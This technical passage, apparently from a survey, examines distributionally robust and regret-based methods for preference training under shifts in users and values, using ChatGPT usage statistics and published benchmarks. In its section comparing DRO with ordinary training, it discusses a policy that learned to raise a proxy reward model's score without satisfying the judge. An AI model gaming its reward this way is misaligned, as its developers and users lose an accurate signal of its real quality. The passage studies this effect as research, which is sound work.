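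In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, Hansen and Sargent (2019) use Good's test to help choose the penalty. For a given penalty, they compute the worst-case structured and unstructured models, then measure the gap between them by relative entropy (KL divergence) and by how hard it would be to tell them apart statistically. A penalty is too low if it produces a worst case far from every structured model.

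### A better centre, a budget and a price

A badly placed centre makes a large radius necessary, as in the example with outliers from Dellaporta and colleagues. More data doesn't cure this if the centre comes from a model that doesn't fit. Their remedy starts from a prior guess $F$ that counts as much as $\alpha$ observations. After $n$ real observations with empirical distribution $P_n$, the expected distribution is

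$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}F+\frac{n}{\alpha+n}P_n.$$

The method draws distributions around this mixture and fits the closest available model to each one. It then centres an MMD set on the average of the fitted models.

The mixing step alone could help a developer who has a forecast. If $F$ is the example's deployment population and has the same weight as the training data, the mixture has shares of 55%, 27.5%, 12.5% and 5%. The Wasserstein distance to the deployment population falls from 0.65 to 0.325, and the KL divergence falls from infinity to 0.06. A poor forecast would move the centre in the wrong direction.

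Chen and colleagues separate what the data can establish from what the developer must assume. Their method learns a "bulk" region that contains most of the source distribution. With 1,000 held-out records, they can certify with 95% confidence that the region misses as little as 4.3% of the source. Within the bulk, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population may be replaced by anything. They state that training data alone cannot identify the true $\varepsilon$, so they treat it as a budget. Users like type D may fall outside the bulk, and the guarantee covers them only by assuming a limit on losses at deployment.

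The budget can be chosen by creating artificial shifts from the available data. In a test on California house prices, a model was trained on the eastern half of the data, and its settings were chosen by holding out one eastern area at a time. It was then tested on the westernmost 20%, leaving a gap between the two regions. The average error was about \$107,000, compared with \$123,000 for a Wasserstein method and \$127,000 for ordinary training. A developer could choose a budget for preference data in the same way, by holding out one country at a time. This gives a sensible budget only if a new country differs from those in the data about as much as they differ from one another.

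Gotoh and colleagues object to setting the radius by a customary confidence level, such as 95%, because there is no reason to expect that level to give good performance on new data. They propose plotting the expected loss of each robust policy against its sensitivity to small changes in the population. For KL and chi-square sets, sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. In the example, switching from the first assistant to the compromise reduces the standard deviation from 0.203 to zero and raises the nominal loss by 0.185, or about 0.91 for each unit of standard deviation removed. A curve through many policies would show where further robustness starts to add much more loss. The developer can calculate the whole curve from the training distribution, so it doesn't show how much protection the new users will require.

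### Robust satisficing

*Robust satisficing*, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without a radius. The developer states an acceptable loss $T$ and looks for the policy whose loss rises most slowly above it as the population changes:

$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_Q(\theta)\le T+k\,W(P_0,Q)\ \text{ for every }Q.$$

$k$ measures how fragile the policy is. If $T=0.3$, the compromise doesn't qualify, because its loss in the training population is 0.4. The first assistant qualifies with $k\approx0.364$. The deployment population is at a distance of 0.65, so the first assistant's loss there can be at most $0.3+0.364\times0.65\approx0.54$. Its actual loss there is 0.44. If $T$ is 0.4 or more, the compromise qualifies with $k=0$ and is chosen.

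Li and colleagues compare satisficing with Wasserstein DRO when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. DRO can use that size as its radius, so the set contains the new population. Satisficing has no equivalent of the radius, and its theoretical limit on excess loss still grows with the distance to the new population. DRO's limit is therefore lower, apart from sampling error.

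The comparison is less clear when the developer knows the direction but has to guess the size. DRO then uses the distance to the guessed population as its radius, and satisficing uses the ordinary policy's loss in that population as $T$. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which any policy's loss can rise with distance. The limit favours satisficing if

$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{actual distance}}\le1-\frac kL.$$

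In the example, this means a guess below about 23% of the actual distance. Either method would then lead to shipping the first assistant, so the better limit would make no difference to users.

The methods choose different assistants when the guessed shift is larger. Suppose the developer correctly expects users to move towards the example's deployment shares but guesses that they will go only 70% of the way. The DRO radius is 0.455 and the first assistant's bound is 0.422, so DRO selects the compromise. Satisficing sets $T=0.3725$, which rules out the compromise, so it selects the first assistant. DRO has the lower loss if users go all the way (0.4 against 0.44), but satisficing has the lower loss if the guess is right (0.3725 against 0.4). This is because DRO also protects against shifts in other directions, which raises its loss when the guess is right.

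Li and colleagues' main application is to stock control, not preferences. The planner, who is the equivalent of the developer, knew that demand would rise across a network of locations but not by how much. Satisficing cost less than DRO when the planner greatly underestimated the rise and early orders were cheap. The advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO cost less when the planner overestimated the rise.

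## Do real changes in users and values resemble these sets?

DRO and robust satisficing both depend on a guess about how users will change. A developer can base that guess on past changes. Usage statistics, repeated surveys and benchmarks built from real data all help, though none directly compares the judgments of an assistant's users with those in its training data.

### How fast the mix of users changes

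ChatGPT has one of the best-documented user bases. In January 2024, 37% of its users had typically feminine names, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and by July 2025 the share was 52%. (Both figures leave out names that are neither typically masculine nor typically feminine.) With January 2024 as the nominal distribution, the distances are

$$\text{Total variation}=\tfrac12\big(|0.52-0.37|+|0.48-0.63|\big)=0.15,$$

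$$\text{KL}=0.52\log\frac{0.52}{0.37}+0.48\log\frac{0.48}{0.63}\approx0.177-0.131=0.046,$$

$$\text{Chi-square}=\frac{0.15^2}{0.37}+\frac{0.15^2}{0.63}\approx0.061+0.036=0.097.$$

The same arithmetic gives the distances for some other changes.

| Change | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with feminine names, January 2024 to July 2025 (37% to 52%) | 0.15 | 0.046 | 0.097 |
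| Users with feminine names, early 2023 to July 2025 (20% to 52%) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Messages unrelated to work (53% to 70%) | 0.17 | 0.060 | 0.12 |
| Messages from six age groups, April 2025 to March 2026 | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Languages other than English, InstructGPT's data to June 2026 users (4% to 50%) | 0.46 | 0.94 | 5.5 |

Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that roughly 80% of weekly users in early 2023 had masculine names. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, measured the growth in messages unrelated to work. The age figures are from Thrive Agency (2026), a marketing agency that reproduces OpenAI's monthly tables. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English.

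The last row compares old training data with new users, and current preference data may be much more multilingual. The row also shows that the choice of distance matters. The language change is about 3 times as large as the 18-month change in names in total variation, 20 times as large in KL and 57 times as large in chi-square. The chi-square ratio is so large because chi-square divides by the nominal share, which is only 4%.

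The largest total variation radius that Jian and Yang tried for TPO, 0.2 on group shares, would include the change in names since January 2024 but not the change since early 2023. Changes in individual countries can also be larger than the global change. The share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by about 6.5 percentage points worldwide in the year to March 2026, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports annual rises of more than 10 points in France and Czechia.

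One choice these statistics leave the developer is whether to count users or messages. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that similar shares of US men and women now use chatbots, but men use them more often. Similarly, in the ChatGPT figures for July 2025, 52% of users had feminine names, but they sent 49.8% of messages. Counting messages gives heavy users more influence, and their number can change quickly. The share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% to 19% between March and August 2026, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

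Measurement error can also be larger than the change being measured. Harvard Gazette reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages in July 2025, while Thrive Agency's table gives 32% for ages 18 to 24 in the same month. The extra year of age is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is more than twice the largest change in any age group over the year.

A measured change in group shares justifies a limit on how much those shares can change, but it doesn't justify the same limit for the distribution of individual records. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 for users with masculine names and 0.3 for users with feminine names. If the share of users with feminine names grows by 15 points, the overall loss rises by only 0.015. But if losses on individual records range from 0 to 2, the overall loss could rise by as much as 0.30 within a total variation set of radius 0.15 over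 records, which is 20 times as much.

Adoption figures also give a minimum for the share of users who are new. A Pew Research Center survey, reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. If everyone who used them then still does, about a third of current users are new, and the share is larger if some have stopped. A developer could account for these newcomers by allowing a third of the population to have any preferences. In the four-type example, this gives the first assistant a loss bound of $0.67\times0.215+0.33\times1.0\approx0.47$, so the developer would ship the compromise, which has a loss of 0.4. This assumption is very cautious, because many newcomers probably want the same things as existing users.

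Usage statistics cannot show how similar the newcomers are. Surveys find that attitudes to AI vary, but someone's opinion of AI is weak evidence of which of two answers they would prefer. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that women in the United States are more sceptical than men about AI's effect on their lives, and that young adults are the most likely to expect it to be bad for society and for themselves.

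### How judgments differ and how values move

Preference datasets that identify their annotators come closer to what a developer needs. PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, links ratings of 21 language models to 1,500 people from 75 countries. It averages 20 people per country, too few to estimate most countries' preferences with any precision. Community Alignment covers only five countries but averages about 720 annotators in each. A developer can use PRISM to look for broad differences and Community Alignment to estimate the size of a few of them.

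The Community Alignment research also found that people's preferences vary much more than current models' answers do. If annotators see only two similar answers, their choice reveals little about what they want. If a group would have preferred a third kind of answer, the data don't record that preference, and reweighting the recorded judgments can't recover it.

Repeated surveys show how far values can move. In Gallup's polls, support for legal same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, an unusually large change. Suppose a developer in 1996 had allowed for this change with a set that included every level of support from 27% to 71%. That set would include an even split, so the policy with the best worst-case performance would have no preference between the two answers. The developer would be protected against the change only by learning nothing about the question,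 which is the same problem DPO-PRO has with a reversed majority.

Over the life of a single model, the problem is much smaller. The average change was about 1.6 points a year, so two-year-old data would be off by about 3 points. A TPO set that allows people to reverse one judgment in twenty would cover that. The share of ChatGPT users with feminine names, by comparison, rose by about 10 points a year between January 2024 and July 2025. If these examples are typical, ambiguity sets should allow for larger changes in the mix of users than in the values of existing users.

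People's tastes in AI answers may change faster than their moral views, because their experience of the assistants is changing. *Moral Change or Noise?* recorded shifts in individuals' preferences about moral choices, but a similar study of ordinary requests would be more useful to a developer.

### Robust methods on real shifts

The best tests of DRO on real shifts involve predicting facts about people, such as their income, rather than their preferences. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares 22 methods in seven settings, with models trained in one place or year and tested in another. Its five datasets cover US residents, road accidents and taxi journeys.

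They also separated two reasons why a model might do worse in the new place. The people there may have different features, such as age or occupation, or people with the same features may have different outcomes. Let $P$ be the original population and $Q$ the new one. Let $\ell_P(x)$ and $\ell_Q(x)$ be the model's average losses in each on people with features $x$, and let $S$ be a distribution of features that are common in both. The total change in loss is

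$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb E_P[\ell_P]=\big(\mathbb E_S[\ell_P]-\mathbb E_P[\ell_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb E_S[\ell_Q]-\mathbb E_S[\ell_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb E_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb E_S[\ell_Q]\big).$$

The first and last terms come from a change in features. The middle term compares people with the same features, so it measures the change in outcomes.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the fall in accuracy to changes in outcomes in 87% of the pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, although their introduction gives the figure as 80%. When they moved an income model from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and changed outcomes explained 89% of the fall. The pattern was different over time. A model of public health insurance in New York lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and changed outcomes explained only 13% of the loss.

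The DRO methods included CVaR, chi-square, versions of both that remove outliers, and Group DRO. They were competitive in three of the seven settings and did worse in the others, and their results varied greatly with their hyperparameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because DRO perturbs the training population without any information about the new one. The way they chose hyperparameters probably contributed. They picked the version of each model that did best on held-out data from the original population, which doesn't measure robustness to a different one. The DRO methods improved notably when Liu and colleagues chose hyperparameters using data from the new population instead.

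Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks in areas such as health, education and finance. They chose tasks where a well-tuned ordinary model did worse on a new population than on the one it was trained on. The drop ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a different US region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at unfamiliar schools would answer a question correctly. No method consistently beat the ordinary models. Methods designed for robustness, including chi-square, CVaR and group DRO, could narrow the performance gap between the two populations, but doing so reduced accuracy on the original population.

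Gardner and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between accuracy in the original population and accuracy in the new one, with a correlation of 0.81, while Liu and colleagues found a weak one when outcomes had changed. This apparent disagreement may arise partly because the 0.81 correlation, from TableShift, pools 15 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others in both populations, which produces a correlation even if accuracy in the original population is a poor guide to which model to choose for a particular task.

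A small amount of data from the new population may help more than a robust method. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared their method with others, including KL, chi-square, Wasserstein and CVaR versions of DRO, on 7,650 shifts in which a model trained in one US state was tested in another. They wrote each person's record as text, converted it into numbers with a language model, and trained a small neural network on the results. They then adjusted the network using data on 32 people from the new state whose outcomes were known. For predicting public health insurance, the adjustment raised performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest shifts.

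Thirty-two judgments could also be useful in preference training if they all concerned the same question. If 70% of new users prefer blunt answers, the proportion in a random sample of 32 has a standard error of about 8 points, which is accurate enough to distinguish these users from a population in which 30% do. Learning about the thousands of ways answers can differ would take many more judgments.

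### Same features, different outcomes

People with the same recorded features often have different outcomes because the data omit something important. Liu and colleagues suspected that their income model was missing English proficiency, since most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. When they added it, the drop in accuracy there shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Adding it did not noticeably help when they moved the model from California to South Dakota, so a developer has to look for the missing information separately in each new place.

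*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains that a characteristic missing from the data can affect both people's features and their outcomes. If that characteristic becomes more or less common, the average outcome for people with the same features changes, even though nothing has changed among those who share the characteristic. A change in the mix of user groups alters pooled preference judgments in the same way.

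Suppose two groups of users send an assistant the same draft for comment. In the first group, 90% prefer tactful comments, and in the second, 20% do. If the first group makes up 70% of users, 69% of all judgments favour tact. If its share falls to 40%, only 48% do, although nobody has changed their mind.

A set that lets only the prompts change excludes this shift because it holds the judgments on each prompt fixed. A group-mixture set includes it if the developer knows which kind of user gave each judgment. A set that reweights whole records can include it without group labels, but only if the data contain both kinds of judgment on the same pair.

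Including the shift in the ambiguity set does not guarantee that training will find a good policy. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with the feature within each group, but groups with higher values of the feature had lower outcomes. Ordinary training produced a model that predicted the outcome would fall as the feature rose, and Group DRO produced a similar error even though it used the group labels. Adding information about the group to the model's input corrected the direction. Ramesh and colleagues' method has the same advantage because it adds a group description to each prompt.

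Liu and colleagues expect changes of this sort to be less common in vision and language tasks, because the image or text usually contains most of the information needed to predict the label, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. This is much less true of preferences, because a request and two answers rarely reveal whether the person asking likes blunt comments. In this respect, preference data probably resemble the income data more than they resemble photographs. An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations has some of the missing information, so it may be less vulnerable to these changes.

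A single event can change both the mix of people and their behaviour. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, describe a US online retailer that predicted which customers would stop buying. After the model's training period, the retailer introduced a "buy one, get two free" offer. The new customers differed from the old ones, and large email discounts, which had been associated with customers leaving, became associated with them staying. A standard measure of predictive accuracy, on which random guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The retailer's decision seems to have caused much of this shift. An AI developer who introduces a free plan or a companion feature could similarly attract different users and change what existing users want.

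### A worst case that no hospital would produce

Even a set that varies the right part of the distribution may contain implausible populations. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. Doctors order the test more often for patients who seem ill, so the order is evidence of disease. The model may fail at a hospital with a different testing policy. If the policy can change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

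Limiting the set to the worst 20% of each group of patients doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the original hospital tests 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The adversary can keep only the 20% of sick patients who were not tested and the 20% of healthy patients who were. This leads to the same absurd policy, even though no patient's weight has increased more than fivefold.

Thams and colleagues instead describe the change with a few numbers. If $\eta$ is the original log-odds of a test for a given patient, the new probability is

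$$P_\delta(\text{test})=\sigma(\eta+\delta_1)\ \text{for sick patients},\qquad P_\delta(\text{test})=\sigma(\eta+\delta_0)\ \text{for healthy patients}.$$

The developer limits the size of $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$. If each must lie between −1 and 1, the hospital's testing rates can fall to 60% for sick patients and rise to 40% for healthy ones. A hospital could conceivably have such a bad testing policy. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues approximate the loss with a quadratic function of $\delta$, which a computer can maximise efficiently. Their method evaluates a finished model rather than training a new one.

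A developer could describe a change in values in the same way. Let $\Delta r$ be the current score gap between two answers and $\Delta d$ the amount by which the first is more direct. If users come to value directness more, the probability that they prefer the first answer becomes

$$P_\delta(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(\Delta r+\delta\,\Delta d).$$

If 70% of people currently prefer a tactful answer to one that is one unit more direct, only 46% still prefer it when $\delta=1$. Preferences between equally direct answers don't change. TPO's limit on judgments, in contrast, allows people to favour the blunt answer in one pair and the tactful answer in a nearly identical pair, whichever is worse for the policy. The parametric set avoids such contradictions but misses every change that the developer didn't think to describe. It also gives no weight to prompts or answers that are absent from the original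 distribution.

### Invented shifts in preference experiments

Researchers have mostly tested robust preference methods on shifts they designed themselves. Xu and colleagues changed the weights that an artificial scorer gave to fear and anger, and Jian and Yang did the same when testing TPO. In these experiments, the researchers know the exact size of the shift and can produce as many correct judgments as they need, whereas collecting that many from people would be expensive.

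But a scorer that gives 80% of its weight to anger differs from a population in which 80% of users prefer angry text. The scorer applies the same weighting of the two emotions to every answer. A divided population contains people who want opposite things, and a policy that suits the average may suit few of them. The training scorers in these experiments also gave some weight to both emotions, so the tests changed the balance between two known preferences without introducing a new one.

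Jian and Yang's synonym swaps test whether a model handles small changes in wording. People usually want the same answer after such a change, so a policy can pass the test by ignoring the change. But users in a new country may ask about different laws, illnesses or family arrangements, which require different answers.

The groups were clusters of similar texts, and people whose texts fall in the same cluster may have very different values. The shift to equal cluster shares had a total variation distance of 0.317, almost the same as the change in ChatGPT users' names since early 2023. The size of the shift was therefore realistic, but its direction was not based on any forecast.

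Some experiments use human data but simplify it in other ways. Ramesh and colleagues used real opinion surveys from five countries but treated each country's most popular answer as the preference of everyone there. Sahu and Wells trained models on an artificial scorer's judgments and tested them on human ones, so the change of judge was real, but they did not test a change from one human population to another.

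Existing data allow a more realistic test. Researchers could train a policy on the preferences of Community Alignment's annotators in four of the five countries, choose the radius by holding out each of those four in turn, and test the policy on the fifth. They could then report the loss in the fifth country and whether it stayed below the worst-case bound. The main limitation is that five countries allow only five such tests.

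### Matching changes to sets

For each kind of change, the table lists the sets that can represent it, the best evidence that it occurs, and the information still missing.

| Real change | Suitable set | Evidence | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups grow or shrink | Group mixtures with limits on the shares | ChatGPT users with feminine names rose from 37% to 52% in 18 months (OpenAI) | No matching data on what each group prefers |
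| Unrecorded groups grow or shrink | CVaR or another f-divergence set over whole records | Changed outcomes explain most large falls in accuracy (Liu and colleagues) | Prediction tasks, not preferences |
| People unlike anyone in the data arrive | Total variation with unseen types, Wasserstein, or moments from a survey | About a third or more of US adult chatbot users are new since 2024 (TechSpot) | How much newcomers differ from existing users |
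| Users ask about different things | Reweighted prompts for known topics, Wasserstein for new ones | Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to over 70% (Chatterji and colleagues) | How far people's judgments vary by topic |
| People change their minds | Limits on reversed judgments, or a parametric shift | Support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points in 27 years (Gallup) | How fast tastes in AI answers change |
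| Several changes happen together | TPO's combined limits, or a parametric shift with several linked numbers | The retailer's new offer changed both customers and behaviour (Duan and colleagues) | How strongly the changes are linked in preference data |

Some changes are predictable enough that a developer can adjust the nominal distribution instead of enlarging the set. According to Thrive Agency, schoolwork's share of ChatGPT messages is much smaller in summer and recovers in early autumn. A developer can therefore give schoolwork prompts less weight for a summer release and use the ambiguity set only for the remaining uncertainty.

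## How the wrong set makes a system too cautious

A developer who enlarges an ambiguity set until it includes a plausible change usually lets in many implausible ones too, and guarding against those makes the policy overcautious. How overcautious it becomes depends on the shape of the set and on whether the developer judges a policy by its worst loss or by how far it falls short of the best policy available.

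### Protection in directions where nobody moves

Suppose users may come to want more direct answers, more formal ones, or both. One assistant has a loss of 0.2 with its present users. Its loss rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in the average user's demand for directness, and by 0.5 for each unit increase in demand for formality. A second assistant's loss starts at 0.35 but rises by only 0.1 for each unit increase in either demand. Judging by past surveys, demand for directness could grow by a full unit, while demand for formality has barely changed.

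If the developer sets a single radius of 1 for the total change, the worst case is that all of the change is in formality. The bound on loss is then 0.7 for the first assistant and 0.45 for the rival, so the developer chooses the rival. If directness then grows by one unit, users have a loss of 0.45 with the rival, when they would have had 0.3 with the first assistant. A smaller radius doesn't help, because the rival wins at any radius above 0.375 and the set needs a radius of 1 to include the change in directness. With separate limits of 1 for directness and 0.1 for formality, the bounds are 0.35 for the first assistant and 0.46 for the rival, so the developer chooses the first assistant.

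Li and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for Wasserstein sets. Their upper bound on the excess loss after a shift has two terms that depend on the radius. The first is proportional to the distance between the deployment distribution and the nearest distribution in the set, so it reaches zero once the set contains the deployment distribution. The second is the amount by which the worst case raises the ordinary policy's loss, and it keeps growing with the radius. In the four-type example, the smallest Wasserstein set that contains the deployment population bounds the first assistant's loss at 0.5, while its actual loss is 0.44. The extra 0.06 comes from populations that the same radius admits in other directions.

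The growing term is an upper bound on the loss from caution, and the actual loss can be zero. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, DRO makes the same decision as ordinary training at every radius below 1. A large set does no harm if it leaves the decision unchanged, which makes conservatism harder to measure. Tsang and Shehadeh find no agreed definition of it. Some researchers use the size of the set and others the worst-case value of the chosen decision, but neither measures what users lose at deployment. Tsang and Shehadeh propose using a weighted average of the nominal loss and the worst-case loss. Lowering the weight on the worst-case loss shrinks the set towards the nominal distribution without changing its shape, so it weakens useful protection as well as useless protection.

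Work outside preference training shows that the shape of an ambiguity set can matter a lot. *Tractable reformulations of DRO problems over structured optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) compares a single Wasserstein ball with box-shaped sets that limit each component of the uncertainty separately. To meet a risk limit with 90% confidence, the single ball needed a radius of 0.6. Balls just large enough to enclose the boxes had radii of about 0.46, and the boxes led to much less conservative decisions.

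For text, a Wasserstein set can also include cases that could never occur. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) attributes poor average performance to such invalid distributions and uses a generative model to exclude them. WDPO's small changes to word embeddings have the same problem, because most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any word.

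*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adjusts the shape of the ambiguity set using data held out from training. If that data consisted of judgments from existing users, the adjustment would correct only the developer's estimate of those users' preferences.

### DRO against ordinary training

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that DRO can do more harm than good in preference training. They studied errors in the reward model, which training exploits as it pushes the policy towards high scores. Their policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with only half a billion parameters, answered prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. A reward model with about 184 million parameters, the *proxy*, supplied the training signal. A separate, larger reward model judged the results in place of people.

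The researchers fine-tuned the proxy on 20,000 pairs of answers labelled by the judge, after which it agreed with the judge on 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs. They trained each policy for 300 updates and repeated the main runs with five random seeds. The table gives the highest average reward from the judge, measured as an improvement over the starting policy, and the proxy's reward at the same point. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

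| Method | Peak reward from judge | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| The same average minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO (discourages unfamiliar responses) | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| InfoRM (adds an information-based penalty) | 0.87 | 2.90 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Regret method, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
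| Regret method, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Standard DRO did worst, well below training with no robustness. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive pessimism, but the proxy scores don't clearly support that explanation. A policy that sacrificed reward for safety should score lower on the proxy than the other policies, yet DRO scored as high as the full regret method and had moved about as far from the starting policy. It seems to have learned behavior that raised its proxy score without satisfying the judge.

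The result also covers DRO at only one radius. With a radius of zero, DRO in this set-up becomes GRPO, so a small enough radius should bring its score close to GRPO's 1.27. Wang and colleagues describe searching over settings for the regret method but not for DRO. The simple regret method scored 0.38 higher than DRO but lower than PPO and GRPO. The regret method beat ordinary training only with refinements whose settings the researchers tuned using the judge's scores. None of the runs included the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, which would have restrained all the methods.

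Two more experiments varied the quality of the proxy. When the proxy agreed with the judge on only 73.6% of pairs, the methods' results were further apart and over-optimisation was worse. When it agreed on 95.2%, the results were close together, so robustness mattered less when there was less error to guard against. None of these tests changed the users, and a reward model's score is only a rough guide to what people would prefer.

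### Value and regret

The DRO and regret methods use the same ambiguity set and differ only in what they call the worst case. *Regret* is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss of the best policy for the same population. A regret-minimising developer solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\Big[L_Q(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L_Q(\theta')\Big].$$

Suppose the four-type developer thinks only the training and deployment populations are possible. The first assistant's loss is 0.215 on the training population and 0.44 on the deployment population, while the compromise's loss is 0.4 on both. DRO picks the compromise because its worst loss is lower. But minimising regret picks the first assistant, because it is at most 0.04 worse than the compromise, while the compromise can be 0.185 worse than the first assistant.

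In Wang and colleagues' problem, the uncertainty concerns the average reward of each possible response. For each prompt, the adversary may change these rewards by a total of $\delta$. Taking one unit of reward from a response costs the policy that response's probability, so DRO's adversary spends the whole budget on the most probable response. DRO therefore maximises

$$\sum_i\pi_i r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i,$$

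where $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$ and $r_i$ its proxy reward. The penalty is the same whether the most probable response is the best or the worst one.

The regret adversary does the most damage by *raising* the reward of a response that the policy gives too rarely. The worst-case regret is

$$\delta+\max_i(r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i r_i.$$

The policy that minimises it uses a threshold $t$ and gives every response except the best a probability of $(r_i-t)/\delta$, or zero if that is negative. The best response gets the rest. With rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 and $\delta=0.5$, the threshold is 0.65, so the second response gets $0.15/0.5=0.3$ and the first gets 0.7. DRO gives the first two responses 0.5 each.

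| Policy | Probabilities | Proxy reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top response | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DRO | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The two methods differ more when $\delta=2$. DRO gives all three responses the same probability, so the proxy has no effect. The regret method gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, which still follows the proxy's ranking.

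Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret method's true expected reward is at least as high as DRO's at the same $\delta$, even if the proxy's scores are badly scaled. For any number $j$, the regret policy gives the top $j$ responses at least as much total probability as DRO does. The theorem shows that the regret method loses less reward than DRO when robustness is unnecessary. This is a weak argument for the regret method, because always giving the top response would be better than either when the ranking is correct.

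A wrong ranking can reverse the result. If the true rewards in the example are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, the regret policy earns 0.69 and DRO earns 0.75, because DRO relies less on the response the proxy scores highest. In the main experiment, the proxy and the judge ranked about one pair in seven differently, so the theorem's condition did not hold. Wang and colleagues also derive a guarantee for each method that doesn't require a correct ranking, and neither is always stronger. DRO's guarantee depends on how heavily the best policy uses responses that are rare in the reward model's training data, while the regret method's depends on how much that policy differs from its plausible rivals.

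Caution can also depend on how uncertain each reward is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a corrected reward of $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the developer's estimate and $\beta$ is the weight on the usual KL penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, a response with a mean reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a corrected reward of 0.35, while a response with a certain reward of 1.0 stays at 1.0. But a similar correction in Wang and colleagues' table, which subtracts disagreement from the average, did worse than PPO. Reward models can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they were trained on data from the same unrepresentative annotators.

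### When regret protects too little

Leonard Savage proposed minimising regret in 1951 because Abraham Wald's worst-case rule seemed too conservative. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, show that minimising regret can give too little protection against bad cases. In their example, a planner chooses a site for a hub without knowing where its customers will be, and the cost is the squared distance to each customer. The site with the lowest worst-case regret had a higher worst-case cost than the ordinary site for every size of shift in customer locations, and a higher cost when there was no shift. Regret counts a missed opportunity as heavily as an equally large loss, so the planner gave up protection to do better in populations where costs would have been low anyway.

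Kurtz and van Parys instead propose measuring, at each radius, the gap between a policy's worst-case loss and the lowest worst-case loss any policy could achieve. They then choose the policy whose largest gap is smallest. In the four-type example with Wasserstein sets, the compromise's largest gap is 0.185, at a radius of zero. The first assistant's gap grows from 0.1 at a radius of 0.65 to 0.185 at about 0.86. The developer therefore ships the compromise only if the radii under consideration extend above about 0.86, whereas DRO selects it at any radius above 0.4. This method makes the choice less sensitive to one guessed radius, but the developer still has to choose the ground cost and the largest radius.

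### A radius that grows as the policy drifts

The full version of Wang and colleagues' regret method also avoids paying for protection too early. Near the start of training, the policy's answers resemble those of the reference model, and the proxy is usually more reliable on familiar answers. As the policy changes, it produces answers that the proxy has never scored. The researchers therefore let the radius grow with the KL divergence between the current policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

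$$\delta(x)=\delta_0+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Their justification is a standard inequality. If $h(y)$ is the size of the proxy's error on response $y$, then for any $\lambda>0$

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

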